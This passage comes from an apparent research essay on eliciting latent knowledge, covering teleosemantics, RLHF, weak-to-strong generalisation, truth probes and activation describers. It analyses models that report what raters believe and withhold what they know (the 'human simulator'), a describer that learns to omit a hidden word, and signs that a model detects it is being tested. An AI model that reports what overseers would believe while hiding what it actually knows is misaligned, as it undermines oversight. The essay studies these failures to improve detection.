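| Picture up, diamond gone | A diamond | Right |
| Picture up, diamond back on pedestal | A diamond | Right |
| No picture, diamond gone | An empty pedestal | Wrong |

The forecast depends on whether the picture is up, but once it is, the diamond makes no difference to the forecast. By this test, the predictor knows that something is covering the camera, but the test gives no sign that it knows the diamond has gone. It may still know, because the criteria are meant as strong evidence of knowledge, not as requirements for it. Christiano and colleagues also leave open which change of facts to consider. If the footage ran until the picture fell down, the diamond would matter again. For now, it is safer for the owner to ask whether the camera shows what is in the room.

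The test gives a different result for the reporter, because its loss depends on labels. In easy scenes, a human simulator's states are correlated with the diamond, because people can see whether it is there. But if the diamond had gone and the labeller had still believed it was there, the label would have been "yes" and the simulator's loss would have stayed at zero. Its low loss therefore comes from the correlation with the labeller's belief. A direct translator's low training loss has the same source, but the translator also reads states that already helped the predictor forecast. So a predictor can meet the criterion for representing tampering while the simulator attached to it does not, in which case the system contains information that its answers leave out.

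Papineau's theory can also apply to the predictor's states. He allows one part of a perceptual system to be the consumer of another, as when a mechanism that represents whole objects uses the output of one that detects edges. Inside the predictor, the consumer of a "diamond" state would be the later step that draws the diamond in the forecast footage. That step succeeds if the camera records a diamond, so the state might mean only that a diamond will appear on the screen.

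A predictor that allows for tampering gives some reason to reject the reading that its "diamond" state is about the screen. The state may be off when the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will show the thief's picture of a diamond. If the state were about the screen, it would be wrong even though the forecast was right. A better reading is that the state means an uncovered camera would show a diamond. That is closer to what the owner wants, but it is still true when there is a good fake on the pedestal. To rule out the fake, the predictor would have to use the same state to forecast something that depends on the stone itself, such as how well it conducts heat.

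## What human feedback selects for in language models

The vault's reporter is imaginary, but developers train real language models on people's judgements. Philosophers have begun to apply teleosemantics to this training, and they disagree about what it leads models to represent. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training a model to be accurate gives it internal states that represent the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) starts from the same kind of theory but concludes that such training directs a model's states towards human beliefs.

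### How preferences change a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. In preference tuning, people called raters, who play the labeller's part here, compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A standard formula connects the scores with the choices:

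Pr(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability that the labeller chooses A is one half, and it rises as A's lead grows. Training then adjusts the language model to give answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation aims at the same trade-off but trains the language model on the labeller's choices without a separate reward model.

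If training reaches the best trade-off, then

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The smaller β is, the more the raters' preferences change the model.

### Selection for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. And evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information. They argue that a fine-tuned model can meet both conditions, in roughly these steps:

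1. People who write text and rate answers are in contact with the world, so what they produce carries information about it.
2. Training is a kind of selection, which keeps the internal states that help a model to succeed and so gives those states functions.
3. When raters prefer the more accurate answer, success depends on how the world is and not only on patterns in language.
4. States that help the model to give accurate answers therefore persist because they carry information about the world.
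5. Those states have the function of carrying that information, so they represent the world.

They argue that information can arrive through other people, pointing out that most of us have never been near enriched uranium. We learned about it from others, and our thoughts are still about uranium. To show how accuracy becomes the standard of success, they imagine raters who rank answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood each contains.

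The model may sometimes make things up and still have states whose function is to track facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière also limit the conclusion to subjects in which the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main opponents think that a model trained on text can have states only about patterns in text. The argument from human feedback is effective against that view, because one of two equally fluent answers may be true and the other false. But a rater's belief is not a pattern in text either, and it can also lead the rater to prefer one of two equally fluent answers. In one passage, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the states as tracking the world in ways that help the model "satisfy human preferences for truthfulness", which makes tracking the world a means of satisfying people.

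In a footnote, they dismiss worries about whether content is determinate as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That attitude is reasonable for the toad but harder to defend for a fine-tuned model, because the model's answers depend on whether its states follow the facts or people's beliefs.

### Selection for agreement

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concentrates on the requirement of a selection history, which it considers a serious and neglected difficulty for current models. It concludes that the internal features of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning, it holds, then redirects representation towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs. The steps below are a reconstruction of how a teleosemanticist could reach the conclusion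 about fine-tuning:

1. A state's function is the effect that explains why training kept it.
2. Fine-tuning keeps a state to the extent that it helps the model to give answers that raters prefer.
3. Raters who try to choose the true answer choose the answer they believe.
4. Information about the facts therefore helps the model only where the facts agree with what raters believe.
5. What explains the state's survival is the information it carries about raters' beliefs, so it represents those beliefs.

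Both arguments rely on past successes, as Millikan's does with the frog, but for Coelho Mollo and Millière the model succeeds when its answer is accurate, while on the reconstruction it succeeds when raters prefer its answer. Where raters are right, the same answers count as successes on both accounts.

The last step of the reconstruction overlooks a possibility. By the reasoning that Neander accepted for the toad, a state that helps the model agree with raters by tracking facts could have both the function of tracking facts and the function of producing agreement. But a rule that prefers ends to means treats the two cases differently. It selects the worm, the distal item, for the toad, because the toad responds to the retinal impression as a means of catching the worm. It selects the raters' beliefs for the model, because the model tracks the facts as a means of agreeing with raters.

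*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in understanding it, without having states that are directed at it. That may be true, and it would help explain why fine-tuned models are so useful. But it helps little with ELK, because competence that depends on people's beliefs fails where those beliefs are false.

### A question about goldfish

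We can compare the two arguments on a question that most raters get wrong. Suppose the prompt is "How long can a goldfish remember things?" Goldfish can remember what they have learned for weeks, but suppose 80% of raters think they forget within seconds and so prefer the false answer. To fit these choices, the reward model must score the false answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. If β is 0.5, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the false answer by e^(1.39/0.5), which is about 16. A model that gave the true answer 80% of the time before fine-tuning would give it 20% of the time afterwards.

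These numbers are invented and apply to one question in isolation. A real model uses the same weights for many questions, so what it learns from other comparisons could weaken or strengthen the effect.

Before fine-tuning, the model may well have one state that tracks how long goldfish remember and another that tracks what people say about it. Both help it predict text, because the training data include biology papers as well as jokes about goldfish. Fine-tuning on this question gives the second state more influence over the answer and the first less. The raters' belief explains this change. Training would have pushed the answer the same way if goldfish really did forget within seconds and raters still believed so, but the other way if raters had known how long goldfish actually remember.

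On this question, Coelho Mollo and Millière's fourth step fails because information about the world made the model less successful. But "toward human beliefs" could mean either that the model comes to represent goldfish as people believe them to be, or that it comes to represent the fact that people believe this. A child whose teacher tells her that goldfish forget within seconds ends up with a false belief about goldfish, not a true belief about her teacher. By the reasoning of the uranium example, a model that picked up the raters' mistake in the same way would have a false representation of goldfish.

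The model's answer to the question does not show which of these has happened. Another task might. Suppose the model has to continue a laboratory record in which a goldfish has learned to press a lever for food and returns to the lever after a week away:

| What drives the model's answer | Answer to the question | Continuation of the record |
|---|---|---|
| The fact about goldfish | Weeks | The fish presses the lever |
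| The raters' mistake, learned as a fact about goldfish | Seconds | The fish has to learn again |
| A representation of what people believe | Seconds | The fish presses the lever |

The model in the last row is a human simulator, the only one that has the information and leaves it out. The model in the middle row is honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense, because its answer matches its own best guess, and no method of eliciting its knowledge could make it give the right answer.

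Neither argument shows whether fine-tuning will produce the mistaken model or the simulator, but there is some reason to expect the simulator. Raters reward the answer about memory, and the model can produce that answer using a state it already has. Changing its other predictions about goldfish would earn no further reward.

Raters judge answers by their style as well as by what they believe. Mitchell, in a doctoral dissertation on training language models, observed that people often prefer a more eloquent answer to a more factual one. A state in a fine-tuned model might therefore track a mixture of belief and style for which we have no word. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models have partly "alien" contents, because the pressures that shape them are so unlike those that shaped us.

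### Raters who are usually right

A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters are right often enough for the truth to explain a model's success. The facts partly explain raters' choices, since people's true beliefs are seldom true by accident. If training kept a state that tracked the truth, we could fairly explain why it was kept by its connection with the truth.

Teleosemantics does not require success to be common, as the vervet monkeys' eagle call showed. But the monkeys gained nothing from calls set off by clouds, whereas in fine-tuning a false answer that raters believe earns as much reward as a true one. A state that tracks raters' beliefs is therefore rewarded even when the raters are wrong, as the human simulator was when a reflection fooled the labeller. The reply shows how a truth-tracking state could get its content, but it gives no reason to think training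 would keep that state when a belief-tracking one earns more reward.

Another reply is that developers tell raters to reward truth. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* gives this some support by arguing that fine-tuning on human feedback tends to select against inappropriate outputs because they are inappropriate, whereas learning to predict text does not. Giving true answers can therefore become part of the model's task, because the quality of its outputs helped cause its present dispositions, even though it did so through human raters.

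A rater who follows instructions to pick the true answer will try to ignore eloquence, and she may look up goldfish and discover that she was wrong about them. The instructions also make truth the standard for her choice, so if she picks the false answer, she has made a mistake about goldfish rather than accurately reported her own opinion.

But unless the rater checks, she has only her beliefs to go on. She rejects the true answer, "weeks", because she thinks it is false, and the training program makes that answer less probable. The instruction reflects what the developers wanted the training to select for, and in most cases the training will have selected for it. On the goldfish question it selected against the true answer, although every rater did her best to follow the instruction.

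### Outcomes that nobody rates

Some training doesn't rely on human raters. When a model writes a computer program, developers can run the program and reward the model if it passes a set of tests. If most engineers would wrongly expect a piece of code to work, a model that shares or imitates their belief will lose reward when the code fails. This seems much closer to the case of the toad's meal, because the reward depends on what the code does rather than on what a rater believes about it.

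Tests are easiest to find where misconceptions like the one about goldfish matter least. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, notes that passing a test gives a quick and unambiguous reward, whereas checking a claim about a historical figure's life requires an expert or a model that can search the web. It considers both too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning at the scale required. A model could also learn to produce whatever passes the tests, as with the machine that tests the vault's stone. People write the tests, and they may not test for a fault that none of them has thought of.

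Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a case in which training favoured facts without any tests or ratings. Researchers trained a model only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. They found directions in its activation space that encoded whether each square was empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent. When they altered the activations as though a piece had changed sides, the model's predictions of the next legal move changed to match. Which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, whatever the players believe. A player who misremembers the board may choose a bad move, but if the transcripts contain only legal games, the mistake never puts an illegal move into the training data.

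Ordinary writing has no such rule to keep false sentences out. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore make only a tentative claim for text prediction alone, and think it most plausible in subjects with formal constraints. They are now more interested in models that control robots. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot choose actions that change the world as intended. A robot that reaches for a cup where people wrongly believe it to be will fail to grasp it. But the training data still include people's annotations of tasks, so these models depend partly on what people believe.

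Suppose developers fine-tune one model on both tests of its programs and human ratings of its answers. If the model used a single state for "true" on every subject, the tests would favour a state that tracks facts, and this might improve its answers about goldfish. But it could instead learn to rely on facts when it writes code and on popular belief when it talks about animals, which would earn more reward than relying on facts throughout. Theories of content do not predict which outcome is more likely.

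### Functions from deployment

In all these arguments, a state's function comes from the history of its training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a contribution to the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes that it comes from people's purposes instead. A system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

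If a part of the system contributes to the system's function by doing something, then doing that is the part's function, even if nobody knows how the part works. Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but on the deployment account the minerals still had the function of forming plates, because that is how they helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

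This allows for mistakes, since a part can fail to make its contribution. It also seems to suit interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal states partly to predict and prevent failures in the tasks people now use it for. Those tasks may differ from the ones that shaped the model in training.

On this view, the chatbot as a whole makes an error when it answers "seconds", even if every rater believed that answer, because people deployed it to answer factual questions. However, this makes truth the standard by stipulation, and the same standard would apply to any model that people put to the same use. Suppose a polling company uses a copy of the human simulator to predict what the public would say about goldfish. "Seconds" is then correct for that copy, because it is what the public would say. The two copies have the same weights and give the same outputs, so the difference in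 their functions cannot explain why either gives that answer.

The functions of the parts might explain more, because they depend on what the parts do. The part of the simulator that represents people's beliefs helps the chatbot answer factual questions because people are usually right. It contributes by carrying information about beliefs, and so usually about facts as well. By the definition, it seems to have the function of carrying both kinds of information, so the distality problem returns in a theory that was supposed to avoid the uncertainties of training history.

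If the part's function is to carry information about people's beliefs, it works as it should on the goldfish question, and the mistake is using it to answer a question about goldfish. If its function is to carry information about facts, it has failed. The description in terms of beliefs is more useful for predicting the chatbot's errors, because it implies that they will occur where people are wrong. But finding that description requires examining the mechanism, since the deployers' purpose only determines which outputs count as errors.

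### What the answer was optimised to reflect

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, defends a version of teleosemantics in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. Purely statistical theories have trouble explaining why a map is about a city and not the other way round, since each carries information about the other. On Demski's view, the map is about the city because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the city. Similarly, if someone tells you that your hair is a mess, the words are about your hair because the speaker chose them to fit it. The words don't mean that the speaker dislikes you, even if you can infer that from them.

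Two such processes produce a fine-tuned model's answer. People adjust their beliefs to fit the world, and training adjusts the model's weights to fit people's choices. If only the adjustment of the weights counts, the answer about goldfish means something about raters. A commenter asked Demski whether we might also need to know the goals of the people who shaped a concept to find out what it refers to. If we do, the raters' attempt to reward truth counts too, and the answer is a bad attempt to reflect goldfish. Demski's formula fits both readings until we decide whose optimisation matters.

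Demski also thinks that when we ask a question, we want its answer to be optimised for accuracy separately from other answers. Fine-tuning does not do this for a question that raters never saw. It adjusts the weights to improve answers to other questions, and those weights then produce the new answer. The new answer would be optimised for accuracy in its own right only if the model selected it for its fit with the model's own information about goldfish, roughly as a direct translator does.

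He recommends that we stop looking for a single notion of meaning and instead distinguish between the information something carries, what someone intended it to convey, and what it means in a language community. For ELK, he finds it plausible that we care about the information. The goldfish example supports this. If the model answers "seconds" but continues the laboratory record with the fish pressing the lever, then some state inside it carries the missing information, whatever we decide the answer meant. The practical difficulty is finding that state with help from people who may share the mistake.

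## Experiments that separate truth from the labeller's belief

A direct translator and a human simulator agree wherever people are right, so an ordinary test hardly separates them. Researchers need one that crosses truth with belief and has plenty of statements in all four groups:

| | The labeller would believe it | The labeller would not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Both reporters answer "yes" | Translator "yes", simulator "no" |
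| False | Translator "no", simulator "yes" | Both reporters answer "no" |

Comparing the two cells in a column holds belief fixed and varies the truth, while comparing the two cells in a row does the reverse. Suppose each cell has 100 statements, and a reporter answers "yes" to 90 and 70 in the top row and to 40 and 10 in the bottom row. Truth then raises the share of "yes" answers by 50 percentage points in the first column and 60 in the second. Belief raises it by 20 points in the top row and 30 in the bottom, so this reporter's answers depend on both, but more strongly on truth.

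Experimenters have to know which statements are true to mark such a test, so they cannot use themselves as the mistaken labeller. Instead, they use someone who knows less: a weaker model, a character in the prompt, people of an earlier century, or a reader who sees only the input text. But a reporter that simulated the experimenters would pass any test they marked from their own knowledge.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

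In 2023 Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong pretrained model, the student, only on the predictions of a weak model, which served as the labeller. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student at about the level of GPT-4 with a labeller at about the level of GPT-2 recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. Training rewarded the student for matching the labeller's mistakes as well as its correct answers, but the student did not copy all the mistakes. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

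We can't tell from the gain in accuracy how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copied. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student is right on 80. The student may have kept all 60 correct answers and repeated 20 of the 40 mistakes. Or it may have got 10 of those 60 questions wrong and repeated only 10 of the mistakes, in which case it followed the supervisor's false beliefs half as often.

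*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student model with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after training on labels from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. The study paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and tested the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. It attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the student can combine its own knowledge with different knowledge from the supervisor. The training method, from Burns and colleagues, also gave weight to the student's own confident answers, so the supervisor's labels were not the only influence on the student.

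The gain may also arise because the student has more capacity than the supervisor, is penalised more strongly for complicated solutions, or stops training before it has fully absorbed the supervisor's errors. If early stopping explains the gain, further training on the same labels would undo some of it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* removes these differences in its first analysis, where both models solve the same kind of regression problem and the student trains until it stops improving. It then studies how the result depends on the number of examples the supervisor labels. When the student also has more capacity, the result depends on both that number and the student's size.

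Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse simple models in which a student can beat its supervisor. In one, the student learns easy features of the task from the labels and relies on its earlier training for harder features that the supervisor cannot capture. Similarly, an ELK reporter would need to learn from the labels that the question is about the diamond, then take the diamond's location from the predictor.

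A more worrying result concerns which errors the student inherits. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) models the student as a projection, P, that keeps only the part of the labels the student can represent. Let f be the truth and e the supervisor's error. If the student can represent the truth exactly, then

student's answers = P(f + e) = f + Pe

The student inherits only Pe, the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Suppose one supervisor has an error of size 0.1, all of which the student can represent, and another has an error of size 0.3, of which the student can represent only 0.05. The student does better with the second supervisor, even though that supervisor is less accurate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* also proves that deciding how much to trust each of several supervisors based only on their errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice for a particular student.

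In this simple model, the student would mostly not learn the labeller's random slips, but it could learn her mistakes about reflections. A student that could represent every pattern would learn all her errors. The early results are therefore only limited reassurance about very capable models and labellers who make predictable mistakes.

The experiments distinguish the truth from a weak supervisor's answers, but not from what a well-informed person would answer, because competent people wrote or checked the benchmark's answers and much of the text the student was first trained on.

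### What a probe has to show

A model may hold information that its answers leave out, so other researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often use a probe, a small model trained to read a property from those activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, which amounts to measuring how far the activations lie along some direction.

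In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks without labels for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. The next year, Farquhar and colleagues found that methods of this kind could detect the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the truth.

Also in 2023, according to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained a name such as "Bob". Probes on the middle layers could often still recover the correct answer. For example, if Bob's sums were always one too high, a model might output 8 for 3 + 4 while a probe could still recover 7 from its activations. Because the design holds the sum fixed and varies whose answer the model should give, it separates the truth from Bob's answer, but not from what a competent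 person would say.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for an internal state to count as something like a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state gives mostly correct verdicts on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, so that it treats a statement and its negation as opposites and gives the same verdict when someone rephrases a statement.
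- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in a way suited to a belief, when it works out what to output.

Accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a probe tracks truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

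More varied sentences would catch that failure, but they would not rule out every alternative to truth. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where true statements are usually also accepted by scientists or easy for anyone to check online. Testing for coherence does not help much, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out.

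Uniformity and use exclude more, but a human simulator could satisfy them too. It might have one internal state for what people believe about any subject and use that state whenever it answered a question. To detect this, researchers would have to test use on a task where the facts and people's beliefs lead to different results. In the earlier goldfish example, they could alter the state that supposedly carries "goldfish remember for weeks", then have the model continue the laboratory record. If the state carries the fact, the fish in the continued record should no longer press the lever. If it carries only what people believe, the change should affect predictions of what people say, but the fish should still press the lever.

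Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions apply to the model's own beliefs, which may be false. A probe could therefore track the fact, the model's best guess about it, or what some person would believe. An honest reporter only has to report the model's best guess, so a probe that is wrong because the model is wrong has not failed at ELK.

### Probes that set truth against belief

Recent experiments suggest that some "truth" probes track the model's judgement even when it is wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on existing collections of true and false statements, then applied them to answers that the models had generated themselves. The scores did not always match whether an answer was correct, but they predicted whether the model would retract it. The study concludes that such probes may track the model's judgement, which would explain why they work less well on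 a model's real mistakes than on simple factual statements. The experiment separates the model's judgement from the truth, but it does not show whether that judgement differs from the model's estimate of what people would accept.

Researchers can also change what a model believes while the facts stay the same. *Believe It or Not* (2025) did this by stating false facts in the prompt or by teaching them through fine-tuning on invented documents. In one test, it turned 40 multiple-choice questions into pairs of statements, one true and one matching the false fact. Truth probes tended to score the false statements as true after either treatment. But they also did this to a considerable extent in the original model, so they may have worked less well on that style of text.

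In another part of the study, the models were told that they had been fine-tuned on false facts and were encouraged to scrutinise their beliefs. This lowered the probe's reading more for facts stated in the prompt than for facts taught by fine-tuning, as one would expect if the prompted facts were closer to temporary assumptions and the fine-tuned facts closer to beliefs. The experiment still does not separate what the model believes from what it estimates that people believe, because the invented documents supplied evidence for both.

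*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to holding truth fixed and varying people's beliefs. Its false statements include some that people of a past era believed and some that they did not. "The Sun circles the Earth" and "the Sun circles the Moon" would make such a pair. The study trained one probe to separate these two groups and another to separate true statements from false ones. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so moving the activations along one direction would hardly change the other probe's score.

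This is good evidence that the truth probe had not found what people of the era would endorse. It is weaker evidence that the probe had found truth, because most directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. With 4,096 activations, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. According to the study, the truth probe may also track how coherent or likely a statement is. The experiment also doesn't separate truth from what educated people believe today, since they too know that the Earth circles the Sun.

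In Canavan and colleagues' test with political statements, most methods' labels followed political leaning instead of accuracy when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The only method that avoided this mistake was a combination of probes based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. As a control, the prompt asked for a statement's political stance, and every method's labels correctly followed stance. In another test, the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, but nearly every method's labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. A labeller who judged facts by her politics would make similar mistakes about the political statements, although political stance is not the same as a labeller's belief.

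The choice of test questions can also remove the cases that matter for ELK. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier probes and a new one on models that play a character who denies facts. It puts each question to the ordinary assistant five times, treats a consistent answer as the model's "default belief", and discards the question if that answer is wrong. This suits a lie detector, because it leaves only facts that the model demonstrably has. The remaining questions can show whether a probe tracks the character's stance or the model's default belief, but they can't show whether it tracks that belief, the truth, or what ordinary people correctly believe.

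### Models that describe another model's activations

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them, or answer questions about them, in ordinary language. Such a describer is the closest existing counterpart of the reporter in ELK, and the target, the model whose activations it reads, corresponds to the predictor.

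A describer can answer correctly without using anything the target has computed. It can recover the input text from the activations (text inversion) and then answer from that text using its own knowledge. A human simulator does something very similar with the predicted footage.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much this shortcut could explain. They used two methods of describing activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without further training, while latent interpretation tuning trains the describer on questions and answers. On six tasks, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the input, the trained describer averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B and Patchscopes averaged 38%. An ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text also averaged 64%. With Ministral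 8B, the three averages were 61%, 27% and 68%.

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which named the right currency 82% of the time, compared with 78% for the trained describer reading the same layer. A describer could therefore score well on these tasks by recovering only the text.

To separate the target's knowledge from the describer's, Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and controlled which model learned about them. The table gives the average accuracy over six attributes:

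| Which model had learned the invented facts | Patchscopes | Trained describer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% |
| Only the describer | 37% | 27% |
| Both | 35% | 24% |

The describers did better when only they had learned the facts than when only the target had, the opposite of what we would expect if they were reading the target's knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the first row comes from a version with more possible answers. In the other rows, each attribute had at most ten, so guesses would often succeed. A probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25%, which suggests there may have been little for a describer to read. But when the describers had already learned the facts, teaching them to the target too did not improve the describers' answers.

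Another version used more familiar names and attributes but shuffled them, so that a person's name no longer helped predict their country or favourite food. When the target was trained on these shuffled facts, the describer reading it gave answers that matched the original pairings better than the shuffled ones. The describer was relying on its own knowledge of what was likely, much as a human simulator relies on what the labeller would expect.

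### Information that the text does not give

Broader training produces somewhat better results. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describers on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict nearby words. They then fine-tuned copies of the target on facts about 100 invented people, again with shuffled attributes. The input was only "My name is" followed by a name, and the describers had never seen the facts.

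With openly available models, the best describers named the right attribute about 14% of the time, against about 5% for a model without this training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The describers could not have got these answers from the name or their own knowledge, so some of the information must have come from the target's activations. The scores are low, but the target's own knowledge of the facts was also unreliable. It answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but was close to chance on yes-or-no versions.

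Karvonen and colleagues also tested 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The describer found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internal states. These tests separate information in the target's weights from information in the prompt, but they do not separate what is true from what the target learned, because the target's training created the facts.

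Other researchers have found these describers hard to rely on. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the describers gave answers too vague to be wrong and, when pressed for specifics, confidently made them up. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion or the describer's own knowledge. A related post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, traces the text inversion to the training data, because about 600,000 of the examples involve identifying words near a given position. In one case, the target was working on a problem about circular arrangements, and the describer mentioned arrangements of letters, then the letters in "BANANA", which were unrelated to the problem. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training in four ways, which made the describers easier to use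 but improved their abilities only marginally.

One way to exclude text inversion is to hold the text constant. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". In one condition, the prompt made every copy produce controlled or uninformative text, so the wording gave little clue to the hidden word. A describer trained only on the original model still often recovered the word from copies that had learned to give hints, but it did less well with copies that had learned to refuse.

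Training a describer on a particular copy's activations made it worse at finding the hidden word, although Bersia and Gaintseva had expected it to become better at reading that copy. For the copies that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, the original describer named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for describers trained on copies with a different hidden word and 35% for describers trained on a copy with the same word.

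Probes could still find the word inside the describer when its answer omitted it, so the information had reached the describer. A plausible reason for the omission is that the word was present throughout training but was almost never part of a correct answer, so training favoured leaving it out. The experiment involves only five words and one small model, but it is a concrete case of a reporter learning not to report information it receives, without anyone having trained it to deceive.

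### Descriptions without a labeller

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the labelled questions from the main stage of training. One model turns an activation vector h into a written description, and a second model turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards both for keeping this loss low:

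loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

No labeller judges the descriptions, so the feedback at this stage does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the world. But the loss favours any wording that helps the second model reconstruct the vector, whether or not the description is true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that these systems can reconstruct activations well even when very little of what they say is true. Before the main training, both models learn from another model's guesses about what the target is representing. The experimenters replaced these with deliberately false guesses. After training, the system explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal version, although a judge found 99.3% of its claims implausible. The share of plausible claims also fell during the normal version's training, from 21% to 7.6%. The false guesses still tended to quote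 the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a similar mixture in four describers that Anthropic had released. A judge who saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the input text contradicted or did not support more than three quarters of the descriptions' claims. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. A new training method that rewards descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations kept most of the useful information and limited the increase in these problems.

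These measures compare the descriptions with the input text, so a describer that only paraphrased the text would get an excellent score. They can show that a description is unreliable, but a good score would not show whether the description reports the target's internal state or only summarizes what the target had read.

Nobody can directly observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 believes that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make that belief more or less likely. Descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned testing in its own output. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts produced such descriptions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing no more often,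 and sometimes less often.

Someone reading only the prompts might have made the same distinctions, since benchmark questions are easy to recognise. A third manipulation is harder to explain that way. The researchers left the prompts alone and added a vector to the target model's activations that pushed them towards or away from a state associated with testing. On all six evaluations, the descriptions mentioned testing more often when the vector pushed towards that state and less often when it pushed away. This separates the effect of the target's internal state from that of the prompt, but it does not show whether the target believed it was being tested or only represented the idea of testing, because the vector came from comparing a prompt that mentioned testing with one that did not.

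They also tested whether a description identified something that the model used. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would naturally end in "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related details, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the model changed its rhyme accordingly. A reader could have guessed "rabbit" from the text, but editing a guess that corresponded to nothing in the model should not have changed the rhyme.

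### Tests that outcomes can settle

If a describer reveals more than the text does, its descriptions should help someone who already has the text. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about what a model would do if the prompt were different. The researchers' system finds an unexpected response, edits the prompt, and samples the model again. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30.

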